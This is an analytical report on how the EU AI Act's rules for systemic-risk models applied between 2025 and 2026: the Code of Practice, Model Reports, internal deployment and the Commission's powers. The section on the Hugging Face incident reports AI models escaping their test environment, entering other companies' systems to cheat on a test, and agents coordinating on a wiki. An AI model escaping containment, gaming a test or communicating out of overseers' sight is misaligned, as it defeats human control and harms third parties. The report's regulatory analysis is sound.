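Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that has not signed the Code will have to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. The Commission suggests comparing those measures with the Code. In such a comparison, a company that uses an internal team where the Code requires external evaluators would have to explain why its team is just as likely to find a dangerous capability. The AI Office also expects providers of systemic-risk models to report proactively, whether or not they have signed the Code.

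If the 2027 developer had not signed, on 1 September the AI Office would be sure to have only the February notification, with its compute estimate. The Office could have asked for more, because non-signatories may face extra requests at any point in the model's life, including requests about later modifications.

A company that stays outside the Code thus has fewer fixed duties before release but will probably face more questions afterwards. Meta isn't on the list of signatories, so this would apply to any systemic-risk model it placed on the EU market. This is a bit odd, since the companies the AI Office knows least about are the ones that needn't send it any test results by release day.

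### No time for review, but reasons in writing

A sceptic can argue that documents due before release can't hold a release back, because the AI Office is guaranteed no time to read them first. The Office has to check the company's conclusions about at least four risks, and testers may need 20 business days to evaluate just one.

The drafters also intended this. They explained in the second draft that developers feared a requirement for external assessment could become "a de facto pre-approval regime". They answered, among other things, that the results go into a report due only at release and that companies remain free to disagree with the evaluators. Under the tests for a release gate, the Model Report is at most a precondition that the company fulfils by itself, with no standstill and no veto for anyone.

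But writing the report can itself change the company's decision. In the earlier hacking example, the model completed 42 percent of the tasks, and the next risk tier began at 50 percent. The company has to explain why eight points is a sufficient safety margin, attach sample transcripts, and name the circumstances in which the explanation would fail. That margin will be hard to justify if the company's own testers think a skilled attacker could reach 52 percent. The company may then find it easier to add the higher tier's safeguards than to defend their absence to a regulator.

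CSET judged that the chapter's standard for risk management went far beyond industry practice at the time. A company that had relied on a meeting and a few charts would need a coherent written argument.

How much this matters depends largely on whether the company writes the report before or after it decides on the release. If the safety team drafts the report during testing and executives read it before they decide, it can influence their decision. If executives choose the launch date in June and a separate team writes the justification in late August, the report will mostly record a decision that was already final. It's a pity that the drafters dropped the rule that the report must match the company's internal material, because it would have helped to tell these cases apart. Officials can still request the record of main decisions under Measure 10.1, but they will see it only if they think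 to ask for it.

The objection to that rule has some merit, though. Staff who know that a regulator will read every finding may avoid looking for problems, or lawyers may stop them from looking. The same could happen to a lesser degree with the Model Report, since a company has to report every relevant evaluation it runs. The requirement to test thoroughly limits how far a company can avoid bad news, but there will always be more tests it could have run.

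The exception for late reports fits the reply better than one might expect, because a company can postpone sending the evidence but must still send its reasons without delay. The drafters evidently considered the reasons more urgent. This is probably the right priority for a company unsure about a launch. It helps much less with a company determined to launch, because officials can't test a confident argument without the results behind it.

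The reports may constrain a developer's next release more than the current one. The September 2027 report will describe how the developer's future models may differ and which new safeguards it plans to add. If the developer wants to launch a successor in the spring of 2028, the AI Office will have had months to study the earlier evidence and will know what the developer promised. The Office can ask about weaknesses in the old tests before the developer repeats them, and it will notice if the new plans omit a safeguard that the developer called essential in the first report.

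## August 2025 to July 2026: the first year, before enforcement

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but for the first twelve months the Commission could not fine companies that ignored them or formally demand missing documents. Companies that complied that year did so because they wanted to, because they expected enforcement later, or because another law already required much of the same work.

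### Who signed the Code, and who refused

OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code of Practice. Its statement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, made this conditional on the AI Board approving the version then under review, which the Board later did. Anthropic said it was signing because the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, principles the company had long supported. It added that the rules would help Europe's economy "if thoughtfully implemented".

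Meta refused to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainties, PPC Land reported. The complaint has some substance, because the Code leaves important terms undefined and signing it creates no presumption of compliance. But refusing doesn't make Meta's legal position clearer, because the company then has only Article 55 to follow, which is vaguer than the Code.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which for release decisions puts it in the same position as OpenAI.

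The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code's measures on release decisions and internal responsibility with the documents of eight large developers. The table below combines the paper's dates with the European Commission's current list of signatories.

| Developer | Status on the Commission's list | Date of the safety framework compared in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
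| Anthropic | Whole Code | May 2025 |
| OpenAI | Whole Code | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Whole Code, signed by Google | September 2025 |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter | August 2025 |
| Meta | Not listed | July 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | Not listed | None given |

None of the three Chinese companies in the comparison has signed. Chinese developers often release their models for anyone to download, which can count as placing them on the EU market, so they may have the same duties as Meta under the Act.

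Many of the 21 full signatories are smaller firms, such as Pleias, LINAGORA and Bria AI, which may never train a model above the compute threshold, so their signatures provide little information about the rules for systemic-risk models.

The number of signatories also seems to have fallen. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter published before enforcement began, counted 29, while the Commission now lists 22, including xAI. The Commission's page gives no reason. None of the large developers named in the newsletter has left the list, so the change probably matters little for the most capable models.

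### A year of good faith

The European Commission promised that during the first year the AI Office would work closely with providers, especially signatories, so that they could place models on the EU market "without delay". The Act also requires providers to notify the Commission without delay.

It also promised to assume good faith if signatories didn't implement the whole Code immediately. This could have delayed the evidence on a new model, since the Code lets signatories acting in good faith send the full Model Report late. A signatory that did so in November 2025, for example, would have had little reason to expect an objection.

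The promise covered the Code's commitments, but the duty to notify comes from the Act, so a signatory that didn't notify the Commission was breaking the law even though it couldn't be fined at the time. The Commission's FAQ leaves open whether it could later fine a company for failing to notify during the first year. A company that still hadn't notified by August 2026 would probably still have been in breach, so a company that missed its deadline had good reason to file late.

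Signatories could discuss the Code's meaning in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Taskforce met on 17 July 2026, about two weeks before enforcement began, to discuss how to implement particular safety and copyright measures. Such meetings give companies some influence over how officials interpret the Code. They also make it harder for a signatory to claim later that it misunderstood a measure the Taskforce discussed.

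Mätzler describes supervision during the year as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. As the founder of Prighter, a firm that represents model providers, he could observe the AI Office closely, but he isn't a neutral witness. The office sent its first formal information requests only on 24 August 2026, after the year had ended.

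### The missing list of systemic-risk models

Outsiders don't know how many models companies notified in the first year. The Commission does not appear to have published any count of notifications, rebuttals or designations by early December 2026.

The Commission also does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. The article sets no deadline, but it requires the Commission to keep the list up to date, which is hard to reconcile with having no public list 16 months after the duties began. Trade secrets are a weak reason to leave a model off the list if anyone in the EU can already buy it.

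OpenAI describes its Irish subsidiary as the EU provider of its systemic-risk models, so it accepts that it has at least one, but it doesn't name any. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who chaired the Code's drafting gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models covered by the rules.

Those three models were already on the EU market when the chairs wrote in July 2025, so the August 2027 deadline applies to them and to upgrades built on the same pre-training runs. A company could therefore have released an impressive upgrade in early 2026 without having to notify anyone that year. To check whether the later deadline applied, an outsider would need to know which pre-training run the upgrade came from, and companies don't have to publish that.

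*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the German news site heise that in September 2026 the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

Suppose researchers estimate that a company trained its newest model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the compute threshold, and the company says nothing about systemic risk. The company may have notified the Commission as required, won a rebuttal, or broken the law. Or the estimate may be too high, as Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models typically are.

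A public list would at least let the researchers see whether the Commission treats the model as covered. They currently can't tell whether Meta, which has not signed the Code, has notified the Commission of anything. They also can't learn from past rebuttals what kind of evidence persuades the Commission.

The missing list also creates a problem for companies that want to retrain someone else's model on a large scale. They may have to notify the Commission if the original is a systemic-risk model and their modification is large enough. Without a list, they have to ask the original developer whether the model is classed as systemic-risk or work it out themselves.

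### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

Outsiders can't read the full Frameworks that signatories send to the AI Office, but during the first year Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks that cover the EU rules, at least in part.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. According to Anthropic's transparency page, the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and sabotage and loss of control. These include all four risks that the Code makes compulsory. In July 2025, Papadatos had found that Anthropic's framework at the time didn't address manipulation, a gap the new framework filled.

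It is hard to say how much of this is due to the EU. Anthropic announced the document as its response to SB 53, a Californian law that requires frontier developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risks. Anthropic says on its transparency page that the framework also serves "other regulatory requirements". SB 53 is probably why the document is public. The Code is a more likely reason than SB 53 for the section on manipulation, because manipulation is less obviously a catastrophic risk than a biological attack.

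Anthropic also has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which it updated in February 2026. Under this policy, it publishes Risk Reports every three to six months on whether to continue developing and deploying its models. Independent outsiders can review these reports. The reports cover some of what the Code requires in a Model Report, but Anthropic publishes them under its own rules, which it can change.

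OpenAI ties its *Frontier Governance Framework* more explicitly to the EU, calling it the public summary of its Framework under the Code. It also uses the document to comply with the Californian law. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, almost ten months after the duties began to apply and two months before enforcement. The AI Office may have received the full version much earlier.

OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. This is the Code's release rule in the company's own words. It also describes three tiers of capability for several risks. For cyberattacks, they are roughly as follows:

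| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give help comparable to public sources, or assist attacks that use known methods |
| 2 | Help small organisations greatly, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

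OpenAI doesn't list the safeguards it would require at each tier, so a reader can't predict what it would do if a new model reached tier 2. It uses all the available evidence to judge whether a model has reached a tier, and may treat a tier as reached if it can't rule this out. This rule is cautious, but OpenAI still decides how certain it has to be.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is harder to reconcile with the Code. The Code requires tiers for this risk, but OpenAI publishes none. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after deployment may deal with such risks better than testing beforehand.

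This view is reasonable because an influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and repeated messages, and a test of the model alone will miss much of that. But monitoring that begins after launch can't delay or prevent the launch. If the full Framework takes the same approach, there is little basis for applying the Code's release rule to this risk.

The loss-of-control tiers are more definite, but OpenAI describes most of them as exploratory too. It warns that they may change substantially, so they do little to constrain the company.

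OpenAI also leaves itself more freedom on external experts than the Code does. It says it "may" seek outside input, including from independent evaluators, whereas the Code makes external evaluation the default. OpenAI's wording could just be cautious legal drafting, since a public summary doesn't replace the company's commitment under the Code.

The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. As the legal provider in the EU, the subsidiary could in principle refuse to release a model there that its parent had released in the United States, but its directors would find it difficult to refuse a product that the rest of the group had approved. The framework refers readers to an appendix of an older policy for details of how the company decides on deployment.

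Material changes to the framework go to the Irish board and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the company promises to publish them with reasons within 30 days. If the company loosened a tier on 1 June and launched a model on 15 June, the public might not learn of the change until 1 July. The AI Office should know sooner, because the company has five business days under the Code to send the Office an updated framework.

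Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic refers in its public material to a separate summary of a Model Report written for the EU. OpenAI says it records its assessments in Model Reports and publishes details in system cards, which it also released before the Code existed. Anthropic lists system cards and Risk Reports among its publications. These documents may well contain what a summary would, but outsiders can't compare them with the reports the AI Office receives.

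### What outside studies could measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on company frameworks from the first year. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed 12 frameworks that companies had published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria, grouped under how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. The criteria draw on industries with long experience of managing dangerous technology, such as aviation and nuclear power.

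The frameworks scored low. The researchers acknowledge that this may be natural in such a young field, but they object that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it kept them.

Clear criteria are central to the Code's release rule, because without them officials can't show that a company has broken its own criterion. A company that promises "appropriate safeguards" for dangerous cyber capabilities could launch with a weak filter and argue that the filter was appropriate. If it instead promised to block at least 99 percent of a defined set of requests, officials could test whether it did.

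But the study is limited as evidence of EU compliance. The researchers used their own criteria, not the Code, to score public documents, and the AI Office may hold more precise versions of those documents. The study came out in December 2025, five months before OpenAI published its new framework. Papadatos, who wants stricter limits than the Code's, co-wrote the study.

An earlier study, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compared company practice with the Code more directly. It matched existing practices to the safety and security measures in the third draft, which was longer than the final chapter. Because the study appeared before the duties applied, it is useful as a baseline for companies' earlier practices but can't show the Code's effect on them.

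The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's rules on outside evaluators with the testing of one model from each of eight companies. The sample includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but also Gemini 2.5 Pro, which falls under the 2027 deadline. Releasing such a model without outside testing would not by itself breach the Act.

No published study appears to have measured signatories' compliance with the final Code during the year. A good study would need the unredacted Frameworks and Model Reports, or at least a sample of them. The AI Office could conduct such a study itself and publish combined results, such as the share of reports that arrived late or the share of models that outsiders tested, neither of which would reveal a trade secret.

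### Did the duties delay any release?

If the duties held back releases, some models should have reached the EU later than the United States. The best candidates are Anthropic's cyber security models. *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, Reuters, 17 April 2026) reported that these models were not yet available in the EU and that the company was discussing its models with the Commission. Landauro gave no reason why they were unavailable.

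The talks probably concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Most American companies couldn't use it either, so its absence from the EU was partly due to a restriction that applied everywhere.

The Code's two-week wait after confirming a Framework is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic had published a framework four months earlier and had probably completed that step. The Commission also had no power to restrict a model in April 2026.

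The Code could still have contributed to the decision if Anthropic concluded that the risks of a general release were not yet acceptable, or wanted to settle officials' concerns first. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, linked the talks to the company's commitment under the Code to assess and reduce risks. But a developer worried about cyberattacks might have made the same decision without any EU rule. Data protection law, commercial plans or a shortage of computing capacity could also delay a European launch, and the report does not show which of these explanations applies.

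A convincing example of a delay caused by the duties would need a model that customers could get on the same terms in both places but on different dates, and evidence of why the dates differed. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, describes the company's work under the Code but mentions no release that the Code delayed. The company argues there for "pragmatic" rules, so such an example would have helped its case, though it may have wanted to avoid a dispute with its regulator at that time.

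The lack of a clear case is unsurprising, because the duties imposed no waiting period and the office supervising them had promised to help models reach the market quickly. Smaller effects are still possible. A company might have spent an extra week on testing before a worldwide launch, which would not show up in a comparison of American and European release dates.

### The Digital Omnibus left notification alone

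In 2026, before enforcement began, lawmakers used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, but not those for general-purpose models. They also did not give the AI Office time to review a Model Report before release. The European Commission's consolidated text, which labels new and amended passages, marks none in Article 52. Steptoe, a law firm, confirms that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the obligations for general-purpose models.

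The preamble to the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), helps explain the different treatment. Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, as were the national bodies meant to oversee and assess those systems. Providers of general-purpose models already had the Code and a single supervisor in Brussels, so they had a weaker case for more time.

The amendments widen the AI Office's job. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office now has exclusive authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. For example, if a developer puts its own model into its own chatbot, the office supervises both the model and the chatbot. The office is also now the sole supervisor of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

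This could help officials trace a risk from the model to the product, because they will also receive serious incident reports about those systems. A test result in a Model Report might look harmless until repeated incidents with the developer's chatbot show how people get around the safeguards.

The AI Office will also handle conformity assessments for these systems, with some exceptions. This could give it some authority over a product before it goes on sale, at least where the law requires an outside assessment. But most of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, and the change doesn't cover the release of the underlying model.

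The extra work may also take resources away from reviewing Model Reports. The AI Office can recover costs from companies when it establishes that they have broken the rules, but it must first pay the staff who look for breaches.

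## December 2025 to October 2026: models used or shared before a general release

The Model Report is due by the day a provider places its model on the EU market, but companies often run a model long before that. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. During that time, staff can use a model to write code, supervise other models or help build its successor, and it can cause harm before it has any customers.

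A duty tied to placing a model on the market does not apply in the months before general release, unless the company's own use already counts as placement. This became a practical problem in 2026, when OpenAI models under test got into another company's systems and Anthropic gave its most powerful model to selected partners about three months before an EU agency could use it.

### What the Act leaves out

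Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development until a model or system goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, in the preamble, providers' obligations apply once their models are on the market.

*Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, treats placing a model on the market as the condition for the Act to apply to the model's provider. If only supply to outsiders counted as placement, a lab could run an unreleased model for a year without having to report it to the AI Office.

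Recital 97 exempts a company from the obligations if it uses its own model only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines build on this exclusion by treating internal use as placing the model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU.

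This inference is natural but not conclusive. Excluding harmless internal use doesn't prove that all other internal use counts as placing a model on the market, and under EU case law a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it.

The meaning of "essential" is also unclear. Suppose an unreleased model writes most of the code for a chatbot that the lab sells. The lab could probably still sell the chatbot without the model, but with slower updates, so lawyers could argue for or against calling the model essential. If the lab uses the model to screen job applicants in Paris, the case is easier to decide, because the screening affects the applicants' rights. The AI Office had said it would clarify how the obligations apply during development, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the final guidelines.

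### Apollo Research's analysis

Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, published Pistillo's memorandum on internal deployment in December 2025. Internal deployment means that a developer makes a model or system available only for use within its own organisation. Pistillo is especially concerned with companies that use their best models to design and train the next ones. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU Act has no such provision, so whether it covers internal deployment depends on how one reads three paragraphs of Article 2.

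Under Article 2(1), the Act covers companies that put AI systems into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A lab that gives a coding agent to its staff in Dublin fits this description quite well. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. So the Act may still apply if the agent runs in California and the lab sends its results to Dublin.

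However, all of this concerns AI systems, while the duties in Chapter V concern models. For models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market. The best textual argument against covering internal use is that lawmakers included "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models, presumably on purpose.

The first of Pistillo's two replies is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The definition requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and another EU regulation uses that phrase to cover use in a trader's own business. Pistillo concedes that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

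The second reply is more persuasive. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model can do little without software that passes it instructions and lets it open files or run code, so nearly every model that staff use is part of some system. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be perverse, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but exempt those built on the most capable ones.

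This argument is hard to reconcile with the same recital's exclusion for purely internal processes. If using a model in any internal system counted as placing it on the market, the exclusion would cover almost nothing. Pistillo quotes the exclusion in a footnote but doesn't account for it in the argument. The two parts of the recital are more consistent if internal use triggers the duties only when it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. The Commission's test is therefore probably easier to defend than Pistillo's broader one.

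Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A lab might argue that this covers a model used only for AI research. Pistillo thinks few such models would qualify, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which the Act covers once the resulting system is in service.

To tell the two apart, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law. That law defines scientific research as experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance per year, and treats scaling up a production process as product research. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour would be science, while a model that finds ways to use chips more efficiently in training would be product development.

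A general-purpose model will rarely meet the "sole purpose" condition, even if large projects can count as scientific research. A company that uses a large model for research in the spring and sells access to it in the autumn probably developed it for both purposes. A lab could object that the Large Hadron Collider is a scientific project despite its size, and that EU data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific research. Pistillo accepts that a project's size may be a poor guide, and that its purpose may also be unclear, since a discovery about how models learn can end up in next year's product.

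Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting only work done before any deployment, internal or external, so the exemption ends when staff begin to use the finished system. The words "or put into service" support this reading. An opponent can reply that those words apply only to systems, and that a model stays exempt until it is placed on the market.

The memorandum also leaves open whether the exemption covers all earlier work (planning, pre-training and later training) or only some of it. However, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a short summary of the memorandum, puts all three stages outside the Act.

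The readings lead to different deadlines for the developer in the 2027 example. Suppose that on 1 June, three months before the public launch, its staff in Dublin and elsewhere start using a coding agent built on the new model.

| What counts as placement | When the Model Report is due |
|---|---|
| Only supply to others | 1 September |
| Internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU (the Commission's guidelines) | 1 June if the agent meets this test, otherwise 1 September |
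| Any internal use of a system built on the model (Pistillo) | 1 June |

The broadest reading would give the AI Office the report three months before the public launch, whereas the usual deadline doesn't guarantee that it receives the report before launch. But a model goes on the market only once, so if that happened on 1 June, the September launch wouldn't by itself require a new report.

The company would have to update its report only if the launch materially undermined its earlier reasoning, and the company would be the first to judge whether it did. A launch usually would, since a safety case that assumes a few hundred trained employees as users won't hold for the general public.

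### Duties that begin before placement

Notification is due earlier than the Model Report. A provider may have to notify before training starts. Lexis+, a legal information service, notes that the Commission has accepted in a question-and-answer paper that this duty relates to the development stage.

The European Commission describes the notification duty as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A lab that trains a model only for its own use, with no plans for an EU launch, could therefore argue that it has nothing to notify, unless the planned internal use would itself count as placing the model on the market. This makes the duty depend partly on the lab's intentions, which officials can't easily check and which could change within months even if the lab is honest.

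The AI Office also learns from the notification only that a model is coming, not how the developer's staff will use it before its release.

Article 55 may apply even before a model is placed on the market. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from the development, placing on the market or use of their models. The word "development" would seem pointless if the Act didn't apply at that stage. But a mistake made during development may cause harm only after release, so the word could make sense even if the duty begins when the model is placed on the market.

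The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duty to manage systemic risks, including loss of control, applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), but not impossible. The exemption could protect research as an activity, while a company that intends to sell the resulting model must still manage the risks during development. However, a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market. If a lab trains a model and then abandons it, the lab never becomes its provider, and it's unclear whether it ever had a duty to manage those risks. The Commission would therefore have to enforce the duty before anyone knew whether it applied.

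Signatories can find answers to more of these questions in the Code. Its recitals expressly extend risk management to development before a model is placed on the market. Measure 4.2, its rule on acceptable risk, covers a model's development and use as well as its release, and the glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. The 2027 developer would therefore have to find the risks acceptable before its staff received the coding agent on 1 June.

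The provider wouldn't have to send the AI Office its reasons at that point, unless the internal use also counted as placing the model on the market. The Model Report must cover the internal use, but under the usual deadline officials would first read about it in September.

The Code also can't add to the obligations in the Act. If Article 2(8) exempts the whole period before release, a signatory that ignored Measure 4.2 during that period would break the Code but not the Act, so the Commission couldn't fine it.

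### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models left the secure environment where the company was testing them, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did this to cheat on the test. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Casovan calls the incident the first major fully autonomous cyberattack. It happened shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

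Euronews sought comment from both sides of the legal dispute for *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports their responses. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it was a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

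An unnamed Commission official disagreed, at least about this case. The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

Scannell has the better argument about placement on the market. The definition requires somebody to supply the model, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the EU market, but its definition of placement does not.

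The official's conclusion could still be right if it rests on Article 55. OpenAI accepts that it provides at least one systemic-risk model in the EU, and the Commission thinks the duty to manage such risks begins with pre-training. But the duty would then apply during testing, whether or not a model escapes. The promise not to enforce it in the testing phase would be a decision about priorities, which the Commission could change, rather than a limit in the law.

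Article 2(8) may offer a simpler route, because it exempts only testing done before a model goes on the market. Euronews says the tests came before that point, but Stan identifies one of the two models as Sol and calls it OpenAI's flagship. Under the guidelines, everything a provider builds on one pre-training run is the same model. If OpenAI had already released a version from the same run in the EU, which outsiders can't check, the July test came too late for the exemption.

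Other commentators were less certain than Scannell. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that it was unclear how the Act applied to the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

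Gori drew a comparison with EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether that defence should be enough for an AI company, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape. The second approach suits Article 55 better, since a duty to reduce risks is mostly a duty to take precautions.

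Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs. But the strongest powers he listed, to restrict or recall dangerous models, apply to models on the EU market, so they are of little use against an unreleased model that has escaped from the lab.

The Commission's handling of incident reports gives some further evidence of its view. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the Act on an incident in May. OpenAI models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If the Act required that report, at least one duty in Article 55 applied to models that had escaped from testing.

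OpenAI did file an EU report on another incident from the spring, in which its agents spent two months writing about 18,000 posts and passing messages to one another on a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission wouldn't say when the company sent it. Fortune (2026) noted that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, whereas the AI Act might. A cautious company might report an incident only to avoid a dispute, so the filing doesn't show that OpenAI accepts the Commission's reading.

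The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which had similar incidents of its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that it asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. It later asked where the EU was affected, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, and officials would need that answer to apply the theory they gave Euronews. A court might eventually have to rule on that theory if the Commission opens the formal cases that Bloomberg expects (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

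Even if the theory is right, it lets the Commission act only after a model has escaped. It doesn't require a lab to file anything before a dangerous test, so it can't delay the test.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should ask which powers could prevent the next incident. He said that market restrictions are among the Act's strongest tools, but that a provider can respond to them by saying it has fixed the model or switched to another. He suggested that regulators clarify what safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. Such safeguards would apply at the stage where these incidents begin.

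### Mythos 5 and the selected partners

Anthropic chose to give Mythos 5, a model with powerful cyber capabilities, to a few outsiders. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 10 September 2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to the model. Selected partners had received it about three months earlier, around June.

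The Act sets no minimum number of customers for a model to count as placed on the market. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers a model to be on the market once the developer makes it available to a single downstream company in the EU. On this view, giving a model to one bank in Frankfurt can count as placement, just as launching a public chatbot can.

If all the partners are outside the EU, whether the model reaches the EU market depends on what they do with it. It does if a partner sells a product there that contains the model, but a partner that only uses it to search its own software for security flaws hasn't supplied anything to anyone in the EU.

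A developer could also argue that its partners are testers, so Article 2(8) still applies. This argument would be convincing if the partners mainly tried to make the model misbehave and reported the results, but much less convincing if they used the model to protect their own networks, because they would then be using it as a product.

If Mythos 5 crossed the compute threshold, Anthropic's obligations as a signatory would have depended on where its first partners were.

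| Document | At least one business partner in the EU | All partners and their products outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Due within two weeks of Anthropic knowing that the model would cross the threshold | The same, if Anthropic planned an EU release |
| Framework | Confirmed at least two weeks before the EU partner got access | Confirmed within four weeks of any notification |
| Model Report | Due by the day the EU partner got access | Not due until an EU release |

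Providers send these documents to the Commission in confidence, so outsiders can't tell from them how Anthropic classified the partner release. If the report was due in June, the Commission's promise of good faith still applied, and Anthropic could have sent an interim version first.

Chapter V's duties are owed to the Commission, and none of them entitles ENISA to a model before or at release, so ENISA's three-month wait doesn't show that Anthropic broke any of these rules. At the time, EU bodies depended largely on what companies offered them. Newman and Figueiredo (2026) reported that in May 2026 OpenAI planned to give the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to a KFGO news report, the Commission said that OpenAI had made the offer on its own initiative, and that the Commission's talks with Anthropic were good but hadn't reached the stage of discussing possible access.

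In April, the Commission held talks with Anthropic about its earlier cyber security models, which weren't yet available in the EU. The Commission linked the talks to the Code, which fits the view that some duties start early.

A staged release could give the AI Office more time to study the Model Report than an ordinary launch does. If the first partners include a European company, the report is due while only a few organisations can use the model, so officials may have months to study it before the public gets access. The developer must reassess the risks when it opens the model to everyone if its earlier justification relied on restricted access.

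But a developer can postpone the report by choosing only partners outside the EU for the first stage. If the model can find security flaws, European companies would then wait longer than their American competitors to check their own systems with it.

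## August to December 2026: the Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission's powers over a dangerous model come from four articles of the Act, which it could not use until 2 August 2026. It can demand information (Article 91), test the model (Article 92), require changes to it or its removal from the market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out much of the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, it entered into force on 10 August, so for eight days the Commission had the powers without the detailed rules for using them.

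### Requests for information

*Article 91* lets the Commission demand the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

Before formally requesting information, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

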